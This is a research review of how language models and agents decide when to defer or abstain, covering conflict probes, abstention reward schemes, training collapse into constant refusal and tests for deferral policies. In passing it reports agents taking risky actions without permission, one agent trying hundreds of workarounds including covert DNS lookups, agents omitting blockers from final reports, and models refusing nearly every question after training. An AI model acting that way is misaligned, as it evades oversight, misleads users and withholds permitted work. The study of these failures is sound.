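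The difference between scores could matter in practice. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 28.7% of the database tasks, so at the earlier costs, reviewing all 1,000 tasks would cost less than reviewing none, at a total of 1,500. If each score follows a bell curve with equal spread for successes and failures, the best threshold on token confidence would lower the total only to about 1,490. Holistic trajectory calibration would lower it to about 1,360. The action representation probe would lower it to about 1,150, and the agent would handle 42% of the tasks alone.

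But that saving depends on getting the score in time. The probe averages over all the agent's actions, so the tested score is complete only when the agent is ready to submit its result. By then, any harmful command will already have run. Mammen and colleagues propose applying the probe before each action so that a person can step in, but they did not test this.

By the end of a task, the internal states may also reflect information visible in the transcript. If a database has just returned an error message, the agent's next internal state will probably reflect it. Neither output-based score used the text of such messages. A comparison with a classifier that reads the full transcript would show how much the internal states add.

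### When a model writes an answer it has rejected

Competing answers sometimes appear in a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes *answer thrashing*, in which the model alternates between two answers to a problem. In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It correctly worked out that the area was 24 but kept writing 48, even after noticing the mistake. Its final response derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as the answer in the next.

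Anthropic often saw this on training problems with an incorrect answer key. Training had rewarded the model for answering 48, so that learned answer competed with the one it calculated. To check this explanation, the researchers built an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output. They followed the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement. They also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to a token from the problem statement. Its output described a classic geometry problem and included the words "the standard answer is 48".

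Both results suggest that the wrong answer had support before the model began its calculation. In a late-layer override, by contrast, the wrong answer overtakes the correct one only near the output. But both results come from a single transcript, and Anthropic does not report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then write 24. The oracle's description could also be inaccurate.

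Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts. It was about 70% less frequent than during Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the earlier model. Besides wrong answer keys, variable names in code also caused the model to thrash, and Anthropic now attributes the behaviour more broadly to memorised sequences.

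Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the answer it intended. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as a list with no items. Anthropic covers thrashing in its model welfare assessments because the transcripts read as distressed, but whether the model experiences anything is a separate question from whether its answers conflict.

Averaged over 40 examples from Mythos Preview, internal representations of stubbornness and outrage rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. This timing resembles human error detection, in which the most informative conflict comes after a response. A monitor could check for that pattern, but a program that compared the answers stated in the reasoning would have flagged the triangle problem without access to activations.

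Thrashing is too rare to support a deferral policy by itself. An agent that fails 5% of 10,000 tasks fails 500 times, but at Mythos Preview's rate, only about one of the 10,000 transcripts would contain thrashing. Anthropic did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and it does not expect thrashing to be common in deployment for either model. The triangle example could still serve as a test case for conflict scores because the source of each answer is known. The scores should be high on such problems before the model writes anything.

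### How often agents ask for help

Deployed agents already defer to people, though not by using a conflict score. Anthropic studied about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. According to a blog summary by Cosmic, a software company, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

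Only some of these stops involve competing candidates. When Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, the most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

| Reason the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
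| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

A choice between approaches does not imply that one of them is wrong. Two designs for a program may both work, and which is better may depend on what the user wants. Anthropic has written elsewhere that an agent can fill some gaps in its plan by doing research, while others are matters of preference or intent that only the user can settle. A measure of how strongly the model supports each option would not distinguish these two kinds of gap. An agent that relied on this measure might ask the user about a fact it could have looked up.

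How often an agent asks questions also does not show whether it asks them at the right time. An agent that stopped at random in 16.4% of turns would produce the same figure. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Researchers could check this by copying sessions into a safe test environment at the points where the agent stopped, telling it to continue without an answer, and recording how often it failed. If it failed no more often there than at points where it had not stopped, its questions would be a poor guide to when it needed help.

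People supervise agents differently as they gain experience, which affects how much deferral they can handle. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking routine actions and step in when something looks wrong. A policy that flagged 40% of tool calls for approval would force them back to checking individual steps, and some might approve the requests without reading them.

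Agents also fail to stop when they should. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer-use tasks without asking for permission. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was answering a simple question when its command-line tool returned no output. Anthropic counted 847 attempts by the agent to get around the problem, including trying to pass information through internet address lookups. An internal representation of desperation increased gradually over these attempts. But a rule to call a person after 20 empty results would have ended the effort much sooner, without anyone reading the model's internal state.

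An agent may also finish its work without telling the user about a problem it encountered, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception".

Adding a general instruction to report problems would help show why a model leaves an obstacle out. If the model then mentioned missing files more often, it probably had the information all along, since the instruction would not tell it which file was missing. It is unknown whether reporting the obstacle and leaving it out compete inside the model. A probe might detect that competition, but catching the omission does not require one, because the record of tool calls already contains the failed attempt to open the file. A system could compare that record with the agent's final message and alert a person when the message leaves out a failure.

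## Training a model to defer when its answers conflict

A developer with a score that flags doubtful answers can leave the model unchanged and add a separate gate that uses the score to decide what the user sees. The developer can also train the model to abstain, basing the rewards on either graded answers or a readout of the model's internal states. Experiments from 2026 tested all three options, but their scores measure confidence or factual error rather than conflict between answers.

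### When answering pays

Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, loses L for a wrong one and earns r for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than r when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

With r = 0, answering is better than deferring when the model is more than 50% likely to be right if L = 1, or more than 75% likely if L = 3. At the costs used earlier, a system should answer only when it is at least 85% likely to be right. A developer could set that threshold with L = 5.7 and r = 0, or with L = 1 and r = 0.7.

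Ordinary accuracy scoring sets both L and r to zero, so the threshold is zero and any guess beats an abstention. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this helps explain why models still make things up. They found that most popular benchmarks score this way, and developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

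Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule included, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two models. They also tested a check for conflicting answers on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who compared models by accuracy alone would reject it.

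### A gate outside the model

A gate could withhold an answer whenever the margin that Nguyen and colleagues measure between answering and abstaining falls below a set value. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two other gates on Qwen3-14B. The simpler one uses the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true, calibrated on 500 questions. The other, a learned selector, is a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 trivia questions to predict whether an answer to a given question is right.

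Both gates scored the same answers to new trivia questions, at thresholds of 65% and 85%. On average, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among the answers shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the simpler gate. Refitting the simpler gate's score to the same 8,000 labels changed almost nothing, so the labels alone do not explain the improvement. Several of the conflict scores described earlier were tested without a control like this.

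The gain is smaller when measured by total loss. At the 85% threshold, the selector showed 20.9% of the answers, and 11.3% of those were wrong. With a loss of 10 per error and 1.5 per deferral, the total for 1,000 questions would be about 1,420, compared with 1,500 for sending them all to a reviewer. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches, the selector showed only 4.3% of answers and 34% of those were wrong, so the total would be about 1,580. It still ranked answers fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its calibration from the trivia questions did not carry over.

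Some of these errors may be grading mistakes. Terven and colleagues had a person review 62 answers that automatic matching had marked wrong, and the reviewer judged 40 correct. The sample was not representative, and correcting these labels barely changed the selector's advantage on trivia. But a gate trained on such labels partly learns to predict which wording the grader rejects.

### Rewards for abstaining

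Most recent attempts to train abstention into a model use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. For each question, the model produces several responses, and each gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. The usual starting point is TruthRL, a 2025 method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

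In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping L at 1. They trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions and tested them on about 100 others.

| Abstention reward | Threshold from the formula | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
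| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Qwen gradually became more cautious as the reward increased. At the highest reward, its wrong answers had fallen from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, but its right answers had also fallen, from 67.5% to 48%. Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining, so it would be hard to set a precise deferral rate for it with this reward.

The problem can be worse for agents that search for information. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that take several Wikipedia searches to answer. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the threshold for answering equals the abstention reward. With a reward of only 0.05, an agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of questions. Without that reward, it learned to answer 49% correctly. Refusing is much easier to learn than a long search, and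 an untrained agent may fail so often at first that refusing earns more on average, even at 0.05.

Their method, AWA-RL, gives each question its own abstention reward. If an earlier version of the agent answers a question correctly with frequency p, the base reward is

1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely. With γ = 0.2, a question with p = 0.3 has a base reward of 0.21, so attempting it pays. The break-even point is at about p = 0.25.

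That setting worked best for an agent that had first learned from worked examples. Its wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 28%, while its right answers fell only from 55% to 53%. A fixed reward of 0.2 left about as many wrong answers (27%) but lowered right answers to 49%, so setting the reward per question preserved more right answers. Still, about a third of the answers the agent gave were wrong, as expected when training encourages it to answer at 25%.

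*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the excessive refusals. Suppose eight responses to a hard question include six wrong answers and two abstentions. Under TruthRL's rewards, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73. Groups like this are common early in training, and the model can learn to abstain widely before it has found the answers it is capable of giving. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap".

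KARL rewards abstention only if none of the responses in the group is correct. If at least one is correct, it penalizes abstention as much as a wrong answer. In an initial stage, it rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Error rate among answers given |
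|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 44% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28% |

KARL answered an additional 13% of the questions compared with TruthRL, with a net increase of 7.8 points in right answers and 5.2 points in wrong ones. The extra answers were right about 60% of the time. They are worth having if a wrong answer is penalised as much as a right one is rewarded, but not if the system should answer only when it is more than 85% likely to be right. The comparison doesn't show that KARL is better at recognising its errors, since it may simply be more willing to answer.

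Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep TruthRL's rewards but then add 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention, where s is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. If one of six attempts is right, abstentions gain 0.67, and if five are right, they lose 0.67. On 17 of 31 test sets, Llama-3.1-8B recognised when to abstain better after training with TIAR than with TruthRL's rewards, and its average accuracy was almost the same. Chance alone would give about the same split, and each method had only one training run. Applying 30% of the adjustment gave worse results than applying all of it or none, which also suggests that runs vary a lot by chance.

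None of these rewards measures conflict. In TIAR, six attempts that agree on one wrong answer have the same effect as six different wrong answers.

### How training collapses into constant abstention

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show mathematically how a sensible threshold can produce a model that refuses everything. Let v be the model's internal score for answering, and let a = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) be the probability that it answers. For a single question, basic reward training changes v in proportion to

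a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m is the average gain from answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of a standard penalty meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty can quickly make it answer more often.

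For a single question this would do little harm, because the model would stop answering only if the expected reward for answering were negative. But the model uses much of the same internal machinery for different questions. Suppose L = 4.5 and the model is 90% likely to be right on half the questions and 20% likely on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on the easy questions and −3.4 on the hard ones, or about −1.5 overall. Training reduces the model's shared tendency to answer, so it stops answering the easy questions too. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

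GRPO adds another distortion. If only one of G responses gives an answer and the rest abstain for a reward of 0, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) when it is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%.

Che and colleagues confirmed the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, without using GRPO. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions caused the collapse. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps,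 then recovered after more than 6,000.

According to the theory, a model collapses only if answering every question earns less than abstaining on every question. The results of Jha and colleagues fit this condition. Before training, Granite was right on 47% of the questions, below the 50% and 65% thresholds at which it mostly or entirely stopped answering. Qwen was right on 67.5%, above every threshold in the table. But a model can meet the condition without collapsing. With a fixed abstention reward of 0.8, the search agent that had learned from worked examples refused only 44% of questions, although it could answer only slightly more than half of them.

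The proposed repair takes abstention out of training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence c, and it earns

α × (1 if right, otherwise 0) + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system applies a threshold to c only after training. The weight α has to be above 1, because a model can improve its score on the confidence part by answering worse. With honest confidence, that part averages 0.79 on a question the model gets right 30% of the time but 0.91 if it gets the question right only 10% of the time. With α = 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1.11, so the better answer wins.

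In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and coverage from 47% to about 80%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 94% accuracy and 98% coverage in a single run. The researchers measured confidence with a linear readout of the model's internal state and have not tested confidence that a model states in words. They also built the training questions to meet the conditions for collapse, so ordinary training data may be less likely to cause it.

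### Better answers or better abstentions

Abstention training can still beat a gate on the original model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether it does so by choosing better what to withhold. They compared methods at the same coverage k and split the error rate into parts:

error rate = E/k − G − D(1 − k)/k

E is the error rate before any abstention. G is the net number of answers that training corrects (wrong answers it makes right minus right answers it makes wrong), divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

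For example, if a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and a gate withholds 300 answers, 240 of them wrong, the remaining 700 include 160 errors, or 23%. If training also corrects a net 35 of those answers, 125 errors remain, or 18%, even though the gate is no better at separating wrong answers from right ones.

TruthRL's advantage was mostly of this second kind. Across three models and three datasets, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer wrong. A gate that used semantic entropy on the untrained model reached 84.6%, but one that used simple answer probability reached 59.5%. The rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

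Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly, then added a gate based on an ordinary probe. At the same coverage, the gate's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points lower than those of two other kinds of abstention training. It did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. The margin over TruthRL is small, but an operator can change the gate's coverage at any time by moving its threshold, whereas changing the coverage of a model trained to abstain means retraining it.

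Training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, but a probe refitted to the trained model still separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as before. A conflict score fitted before training would probably need refitting too.

### Rewards from an internal readout

Grading answers is expensive when a response contains dozens of claims. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, February 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes as a cheaper source of rewards. The researchers had Gemma-3-12B write long factual responses and used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label the claims as supported or not. They then used these labels to train probes on a frozen copy of Gemma.

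One probe finds the claims in a response and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe's score is high enough, the model gets a separate prompt to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the error. The reward depends on their scores and on the frozen model's judgement of whether the text is readable and on topic. Over the first 300 training steps, computing these rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

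The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections as the model wrote, which made the later text more accurate, and 13 came from the errors those insertions resolved. The system chose the best of 32 candidates for each correction. The untrained model, with the same monitor and inserted corrections, produced about 31% fewer hallucinations. Much of the benefit therefore came from detecting and responding to doubtful claims, which is more like adding a gate than changing the model.

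Optimising a model against a probe can stop the probe from tracking what it originally measured. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on the frozen copy, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing its own internal states. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading probe readings on the frozen copy, so they had Gemini grade the final corrections independently of the probes. The share of successful corrections rose during training. The probes were also equally effective at choosing among corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or the trained model, though this test covered only one training run.

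The probes that detected false claims were not used to compute the reward, and they remained useful on the trained model. About 85–88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56–61% of the false claims. The model had not become evasive, as it made 63.4 claims per response compared with 63.6 before training. These results are good evidence that the probes stayed valid over 360 training steps. However, the same grader labelled the probes' training data and judged the results, so any consistent error it made would not show up.

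### A design built on conflict

A search of papers from 2026 found none that trains a model to defer based on internal conflict between candidate answers. The nearest method based on disagreement is from An and Xu in 2025. According to Pan and colleagues, it groups sampled answers by meaning and bases the reward on the groups' sizes, so it measures disagreement in the output rather than inside the model.

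*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) describes the nearest method based on a model's own signal. They used a frozen model to calculate the average log-probability of each answer, then fine-tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest scores and to keep its own answer on the rest. In six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found no detectable difference between this method and the same training with correctness labels. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions, and the error rate among its answers fell from 45% to 16%.

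The main weakness was that the signal could not flag confident errors, which made up 36% of all items. A conflict score would be worth training on only if it caught some of these errors.

What follows is a proposal. Researchers have tested several of its parts separately, but not the whole.

**The developer would score conflict on a frozen copy of the model.** They would first train the model for accuracy, then save a copy whose weights no longer change. For each question, they would use the copy to measure support for the leading answer and for its closest rival. The policy needs both numbers because a low conflict score can mean either that one answer is a clear favourite or that no answer has support. If later training changes only a small add-on to the weights, as in several of these studies, the developer can switch the add-on off to recover the frozen copy instead of storing a second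 model. Scoring would still take an extra pass through the model for each question.

For a few thousand questions, graders would record whether the model and a human reviewer each answered correctly. The reviewers should see the same message they would see in use, because naming two candidate answers could help or mislead them. People should also check a sample of the automatic grades, because the grader in the study by Terven and colleagues rejected many correct answers.

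A simple classifier would use output confidence, the conflict score and the support for the leading answer to estimate how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be wrong. The cost rule then decides who answers. Suppose that answers like "Istanbul" in the 32-layer example, with 97% confidence but strong late conflict, are wrong 30% of the time. If reviewers err on 10% of such questions and a review costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold for deferring is 20%, so the system should defer. If reviewers err on 25%, the threshold is 35%, so the model should answer.

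A developer could stop here and use the policy as an external gate, the option these studies support best. The main reason to train the model further is that a model can explain what the reviewer needs to decide, whereas a gate can only withhold an answer.

The model could be trained to defer by asking a question that names both candidate answers. During reward training, it would always give an answer and a confidence, using the reward that Che and colleagues propose. The deferral policy would take that confidence as another input, and the threshold for deferring would stay outside the model. A separate round of fine-tuning would use the policy's decisions as examples, much as Asaria and colleagues used answer probability. On deferred questions, the target would be a short request such as "I have support for both Ankara and Istanbul. Which is the capital?"

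Training a model on responses that name a false candidate could make it more likely to recall that falsehood later. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tracked false statements that six open models made while reasoning their way to right answers. After training rewarded those responses, the models' recall of the false statements rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for false statements on questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted a statement made almost no difference. The models also became less likely to abstain when later asked about the false statements.

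When a model's request names two incompatible answers, at least one is false, and training on the request could reinforce it. The developer could leave both answers out of the training update, so that training teaches the model when and how to ask without reinforcing either answer. Nobody has tested whether this prevents the problem, so the developer should also measure how often the model gives the false answer before and after training.

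**A second probe should stay out of training.** It would learn to predict errors from other questions and layers, but would never supply a reward, set a training target or help choose between versions of the model. If the conflict score stopped predicting errors after training while the second probe still predicted them, the training would probably have damaged the score. Both could fail together if they relied on the same feature, and only newly graded answers would reveal that.

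## Checking that a deferral policy works

A deferral policy can look good on the questions its developers used to build it and still send reviewers the wrong cases. Six tests would show whether a conflict score improves the policy, and a trial with real reviewers would show whether the whole system makes fewer errors. The tests and the trial all need graded questions that were not used to fit the score, choose its layers or set the threshold.

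### Added value over output confidence

The developer trains two classifiers to predict errors, using the same graded answers for both. The first uses only the output, including the calibrated probability of the answer, the entropy of the full distribution and the confidence stated in the text. The second also uses the conflict score. The developer then uses each classifier to defer the same number of new questions, say 300 of 1,000, and counts the errors among the 700 remaining answers.

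Only the questions on which the two policies disagree affect the comparison. Suppose both defer the same 250 questions, and each defers another 50 that the other doesn't. If the model is wrong on 20 of the 50 that only the conflict policy defers, and on 8 of the 50 that only the output policy defers, the conflict policy catches 12 more errors with the same number of reviews. Grading those 100 answers is enough to measure the difference. A split of 20 to 8 would rarely arise by chance, but a split of 14 to 11 easily could, so the conflict policy would fail the test if its lead were that small.

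Eusebi and colleagues came closest to running this test, but they did not train the output-only classifier. The comparison should also include simple alternatives. For questions about images and documents, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that answer probability and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true were both poor signals for abstaining. Telling the model to consider what evidence was missing before it answered worked better.

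A deferral policy should at least be compared with deferring at random. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) made this comparison for small models that choose actions in the video game Doom, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door. Bailo passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to Qwen3.6, a larger model that reasons before it answers, and scored 600 decisions against a set of rules.

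| Model | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after deferring 30% | Gain over random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | +5 points |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 points |

Deferring by confidence helped only when confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones. Kev and Strands were slightly more accurate than the base version of Laya, but using confidence to choose which of their cases to defer was no better than choosing at random. Laya's result is slightly inflated, because Bailo picked the model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure the result. When Bailo picked them on half the games and measured the gain on the other half, the gain was 13 points.

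But Laya's confidence did not show which individual decisions were wrong. Among decisions with the same type of correct action, its AUROC was only 0.52. The model was right 98% of the time when it should have fought and never when it should have left the level, and it was more confident in fights. A conflict score could likewise predict errors by recognising the kinds of question a model handles badly. The output-only classifier should therefore also get the topic of each question, or a summary of its text, so that the comparison measures only what conflict adds.

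### A planted rival

A conflict score should rise when a model gains support for a second answer, not just when a question is hard. Developers can test this by controlling what a small model learns. *Where Knowledge Collides* did this with fictional people, comparing those who had contradictory biographies with those who had only one. Two more comparison groups would show what the score responds to.

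| Training texts about a person | Conflict score should be | Support for the leading answer should be |
|---|---|---|
| One university, mentioned often | Low | High |
| One university, mentioned very rarely | Low | Low |
| Two different universities, each mentioned often | High | High |
| One university, in two differently worded biographies | Low | High |

The key comparison is between people with two universities and people with one rarely mentioned university, on questions that the model answers with equal output confidence. If the score is just as high for the rare facts, it measures difficulty and the policy fails. A high score in the last row would mean the score responds to varied wording.

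The probe of Qi and colleagues passed a similar check with renamed tools, although they did not match the two groups for difficulty.

When the rival is "I don't know", the developer can plant it by removing information that the answer depends on. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide suitable questions in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets and covers six reasons to abstain, including false premises, missing details and answers that nobody knows. For three of the datasets, they copied answerable maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, which could leave, for example, "How many apples are left?" without the starting number.

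A score for the conflict between answering and abstaining should be higher on the shortened problem than on the original. Length alone could change the score, so a control should delete an irrelevant passage of similar length from other problems. The test should exclude refusals of harmful requests. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) scores these refusals separately from abstentions because they come from a policy rather than uncertainty, although the model declines to answer in both cases.

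### Cause and effect

If a separate gate applies a threshold to the conflict score, moving the score across that threshold automatically changes the decision. But a model that has learned to decide for itself when to ask for help may be reacting to certain topics or phrases rather than to conflict, even if it usually asks when conflict is present.

To test whether conflict between answers causes the model to defer, the developer weakens the components that support the rival answer on questions where the model defers. The model should then answer more of those questions. Strengthening the rival on questions the model normally answers should make it defer more often. Any damage to a model can change its behaviour, so each intervention needs a control of the same size, such as removing an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads. The policy fails this test if the random changes have as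 much effect. The steering experiment with Gemma changed how often the model abstained, but it did so by shifting confidence in general rather than targeting a particular rival.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) show how misleading an experiment can be without such a control. They had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was right when, for example, the group had accepted a wrong deadline. To test whether the model's written reasoning affected its decisions, they cut the reasoning short, and many decisions changed.

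Removing part of the model's reasoning changed some of its decisions, but when Mendi and Bent replaced that part with neutral filler of the same length, even more changed. Without any reasoning, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so disrupting the usual format was enough to push it towards speaking. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, so the content also had a modest effect of its own.

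A probe could not have settled the question. Before the model began to reason, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.66, barely above the 0.63 of a classifier using the conversation's text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98, but by then the activations also carried information about what the model had just written, so the probe may have recovered the decision from that text.

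A model can also have relevant information without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. A developer who saw only the probe's accuracy might conclude that such a model could already defer well.

### New topics, tools and models

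To test the policy, the developer fits it on some topics, then applies the same threshold to others. The policy may fail there even if the conflict score still ranks errors correctly. A threshold could catch 70% of wrong answers and also flag 10% of right ones.

| | Familiar topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Answers deferred | 220 | 400 |
| Errors among the answers shown | 60 of 780 (8%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

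The AUROC can be the same on both topics. But at the costs used earlier, deferring is worthwhile above a break-even error rate of 15%, so a reviewer should see every answer the policy lets through on the new topic. The policy fails if the error rate among the answers it lets through on a new topic exceeds the break-even rate, or if it no longer beats the classifier that uses only the output.

Nguyen and colleagues' policy passed a mild version of this test, beating their margin on two new datasets without retraining. Relign failed because it made Llama-3.1-8B worse at choosing among renamed tools. Even the order of the options can matter. In Doom, the correct action was first on the list 41% of the time. When Bailo shuffled the options, the AUROC of Laya's confidence fell from 0.89 to 0.72, and its gain over random deferral fell from 15 points to 7.

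Average results can hide a complete failure on one topic. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from almost all on one dataset to almost none on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Within the Llama family, going from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. A developer should report results for each topic separately and decide in advance which failures would rule out using the policy on that topic.

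AbstentionBench could supply many of these topics, but results from different papers are hard to compare. The original study used a small Llama model to classify responses as abstentions or not. Kirichenko and colleagues report that it was right on 88% of a sample, while Pan and colleagues put the figure at 82.3%. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used a newer judge and only 1,800 prompts, and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) starts by searching the final answer for set phrases. A difference of a few points between two policies is meaningful only if both were tested with the same prompts and the same judge.

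Moving to another model is a larger change, because a head or direction that tracks conflict in one model has no fixed counterpart in another. The developer would have to fit the score again and test whether the same procedure, with the same number of graded answers, produces a useful score in the new model.

### Errors without conflict

A model can be wrong with high confidence and no measurable conflict. No threshold on either signal will catch these errors without deferring nearly everything. They never appear in the deferred cases, so graders have to check a random sample of the answers the policy did not defer.

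If graders find 15 errors in 500 such answers, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 5%. For a system that gives 50,000 unreviewed answers a month, a rate of 3% means 1,500 errors. If graders find no errors in 500 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The acceptable rate depends on what the system does with its answers. A rate of 8% is below the 15% break-even point used for ordinary answers but above the 6% calculated for irreversible actions.

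The most useful measure of a conflict-based policy is how many confident errors its score flags. If the score flagged a quarter of the confident errors that Asaria and colleagues found, the share of items with an undetected confident error would fall only from 36% to 27%.

Reading a model's reasoning can catch some errors that don't show in its final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained on unanswerable questions 24% less, on average, than the ordinary versions they came from. Their reasoning often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite. A judge that also read the reasoning detected more of this doubt but raised more false alarms, especially for a model whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and question itself. Those models date from early 2025, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks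 in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models from six families also abstained less well than their ordinary versions.

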